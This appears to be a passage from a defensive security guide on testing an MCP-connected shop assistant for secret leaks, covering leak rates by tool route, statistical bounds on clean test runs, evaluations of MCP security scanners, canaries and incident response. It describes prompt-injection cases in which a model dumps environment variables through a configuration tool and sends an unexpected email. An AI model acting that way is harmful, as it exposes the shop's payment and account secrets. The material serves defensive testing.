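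The rate depended heavily on the route between tools. For GPT-5.4, it ranged from zero on some routes to 74.4% on another. Specific instructions reduced one model's overall rate to 0.3%, but general reminders had little effect. The shop needs to test each route from a tool that reads data to one that can send it, because a clean result on one route is weak evidence that the others are safe.

Model output varies, so each scenario needs several runs. Chen and colleagues ran every skill three times under attack and flagged it for further review if it leaked even once. The order desk should use the same standard, since a single leak is enough to expose a secret.

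### Reading a clean result

Suppose the developer makes 300 attempts through the model and finds no canary. If each attempt has the same probability p of causing a leak and the attempts are independent, the chance of n clean attempts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 attempts, this gives 0.99%, or about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

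| Attempts with no leak | 95% upper bound on the leak rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The true leak rate may be zero, but 300 attempts without a leak can't rule out a rate a little below 1%. An attacker who can keep trying may still succeed at that rate, so the test result is not enough to justify leaving a real secret where the model can read it.

The bound also applies only to the kinds of attack in the test. Three hundred chat messages provide no evidence about attacks in delivery notes. The developer also has to repeat the test when the shop changes its model. Repeating the same wording adds less evidence than it seems to. If she tries ten wordings 30 times each and the wording alone decides the outcome, she has made only ten independent attempts, which raises the bound to 26%.

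This calculation doesn't suit the direct test. A handler that gets the same input under the same conditions normally returns the same output, so 300 identical calls provide little more evidence than one. The developer should instead check which parts of the code her inputs have run.

### What automated scanners have found

The scanner that Radosevich and Halloran published in 2025, McpSafetyScanner, takes the configuration file that lists a user's MCP servers and works in three stages:

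1. A "hacker" agent collects the servers' tools, prompts and resources and looks for ways to misuse them.
2. A "security auditor" agent searches the web, research papers and Hacker News for similar vulnerabilities and suggests fixes.
3. A "supervisor" agent combines the findings into a report.

The evidence is two reports on the same four servers that the researchers had used in their attacks. Each took less than a minute to produce, and both identified `printEnv` as a way to steal credentials. The reports otherwise differed, with only the first covering the addition of an attacker's login key to the computer and only the second covering misuse of Slack. Radosevich and Halloran note that more scans may find more vulnerabilities because the agents' output varies. They didn't test the scanner on safe servers or measure how many vulnerabilities it missed.

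Anyone using this scanner should give it a configuration file that contains only canaries. The usual file may hold real keys, and the published scans used an OpenAI model, so a scan could send those keys to another company.

Later researchers measured scanners' error rates. *VIPER-MCP* compared three scanners on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 that experts had judged safe. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's scanner on servers the researchers had tampered with.

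| Scanner | Test | Vulnerable or tampered cases detected | Safe cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| McpSafetyScanner | 130 vulnerable and 130 safe servers | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Cisco's scanner | The same 260 servers | 26.9% | 24.6% |
| VIPER-MCP | The same 260 servers | 92.3% | 0% |
| Cisco's scanner | Tampered servers | 15.9% | 16.3% |

In the last test, Cisco's scanner flagged tampered servers no more often than safe ones. It reads only the advertised tool list, so it can't detect a change in the code behind a tool. VIPER-MCP's own developers reported its high score, and the vulnerable servers appear to include 67 whose flaws VIPER-MCP had found.

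The comparison of 260 servers also provides little evidence about leaked settings. The vulnerable servers had flaws that let hostile input reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command or opening a file outside a permitted folder. The researchers didn't count a tool as vulnerable for doing what its developer designed it to do. A server with `printEnv` could therefore be in the "safe" group, and a scanner's correct warning about it would be counted as a false alarm.

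Results for other scanners are also incomplete. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) found that mcp-scan and AI-Infra-Guard had limited success detecting 120 deliberately malicious servers. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* checked 41 servers flagged by its scanner, MCPInspect, and confirmed that 37 were vulnerable, but didn't measure how many vulnerable servers the scanner missed. *Exposed by Design* ran its scanner, Corvus, on 414 live servers and reported 68 vulnerabilities, including database injection and access to internal cloud services.

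*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) checked for issues its scanner had missed. One person read 120 files that the scanner had passed and found real issues in two (1.7%, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 5.9%). A scan can therefore find some faults with little effort, but the order desk still needs its own canary test.

### A canary in production

The shop can leave one canary in the live server's environment under a name that no code uses. A program can search transcripts, logs and outgoing emails for the canary without holding any real secret. If it appears in any of them, something has probably dumped the whole environment. The canary won't detect a leak of the payment key alone, so the shop still needs alerts from its redaction filter.

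### The order of a response

Suppose such a search had found the canary before the shop rewrote its tools. A staff member had asked about the sender address, the old configuration tool had returned all 14 variables, and the model had later sent an unexpected email. The shop should respond in this order:

1. Disable the configuration tool on every live copy of the server, and call it by name to confirm that it no longer runs.
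2. Revoke and replace every secret in the dump, including any that the attacker didn't seem to want.
3. Review how anyone used the old secrets.
4. Find and remove the remaining copies.

Staff should disable the tool before they replace the secrets, because it could otherwise return the new ones too. Disabling it should take minutes. If it takes longer, someone else should start revoking keys at the same time. Staff shouldn't paste the new secrets into the assistant while replacing the old ones.

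The shop has to replace the secrets even if it finds no sign of an attacker, because the model's host may have received them and other employees may be able to read the transcript. Without signs of theft, though, the shop can plan the change to avoid an outage. Many services allow two keys at once, so the developer can install the new key before she revokes the old one.

### Replacing the order desk's four secrets

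The payment key comes first because a thief could use it immediately from anywhere. The session-signing key is next because it can give access to any customer or staff account on the website. The database password is less urgent in this example because only machines on the shop's private network can reach the database. If the database were open to the internet, its password would be just as urgent as the payment key.

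| Order | Secret | How to replace it | What to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment key | Revoke it with the payment company and install a new one | Refunds, payouts, and new keys or account settings |
| 2 | Session-signing key | Install a new key on the website and stop accepting the old one | Staff logins, and changes to passwords or email addresses |
| 3 | Database connection string | Change the account's password and close its open connections | Unusually large reads, changed records and new database accounts |
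| 4 | Email-service token | Revoke it and install a new one | Messages that don't match an order, and new forwarding rules |

Replacing the session-signing key logs out all customers and staff. The website gives each logged-in user a signed cookie and checks the signature on every visit. Once the site accepts only the new key, every old cookie fails the check, including any the attacker forged. Customers may lose a basket stored only in the cookie. Password-reset links may also stop working if the site signs them with the same key.

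For a routine replacement, a website can avoid this disruption by accepting both keys for a few days. After a leak, accepting the old key would let the attacker keep forging cookies, so the shop should tolerate the disruption and tell customers why they have to log in again.

Changing the database password may not remove an attacker who is already connected, because most databases check the password only when a program connects. The attacker's connection may stay open until an administrator closes it.

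The review should start from the earliest time the secret could have leaked, which may be long before anyone noticed. That time is the first tool call that returned the secret if the server's logs record every call, and otherwise the day the tool first ran with that secret. The review also has to look for access the attacker created for later, such as a new database account or a changed staff password, which would still work after the shop had replaced all four secrets.

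Shen and colleagues recommend rotating credentials automatically and monitoring how programs use them. Both make it easier to respond to a leak, because the shop will already have a tested way to replace each key and a record of its normal use.

### Why deleting the conversation is not enough

Deleting the conversation removes one copy of the secrets, but it doesn't disable the payment key or take back an email the model has sent. It can also destroy the best record of which secrets leaked and what the model did next. Before anyone deletes the conversation, the shop should save a copy that only the people handling the leak can open.

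By then, the model's host has probably received the secrets several times. How long the host keeps requests depends on its policy and the shop's contract, so the shop should ask what it has stored and whether it can delete it. The shop should also search for copies in:

- chat transcripts and memory features;
- server logs, error reports and backups;
- emails and support tickets;
- code repositories, including old versions of files.

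Searching for the old values is safer after revoking them, because the search itself may store them in another log. The search should also cover fragments and encoded forms.

A leaked key is especially hard to remove from a repository. Deleting it from the current version of a file leaves it in the repository's history, and other people may have made forks, which are independent copies. Chen and colleagues report that secrets removed from 107 repositories were still present in more than 50 forks. The owner of the original repository can't edit those forks and may not know about private copies, but revoking the key makes it useless in all of them.
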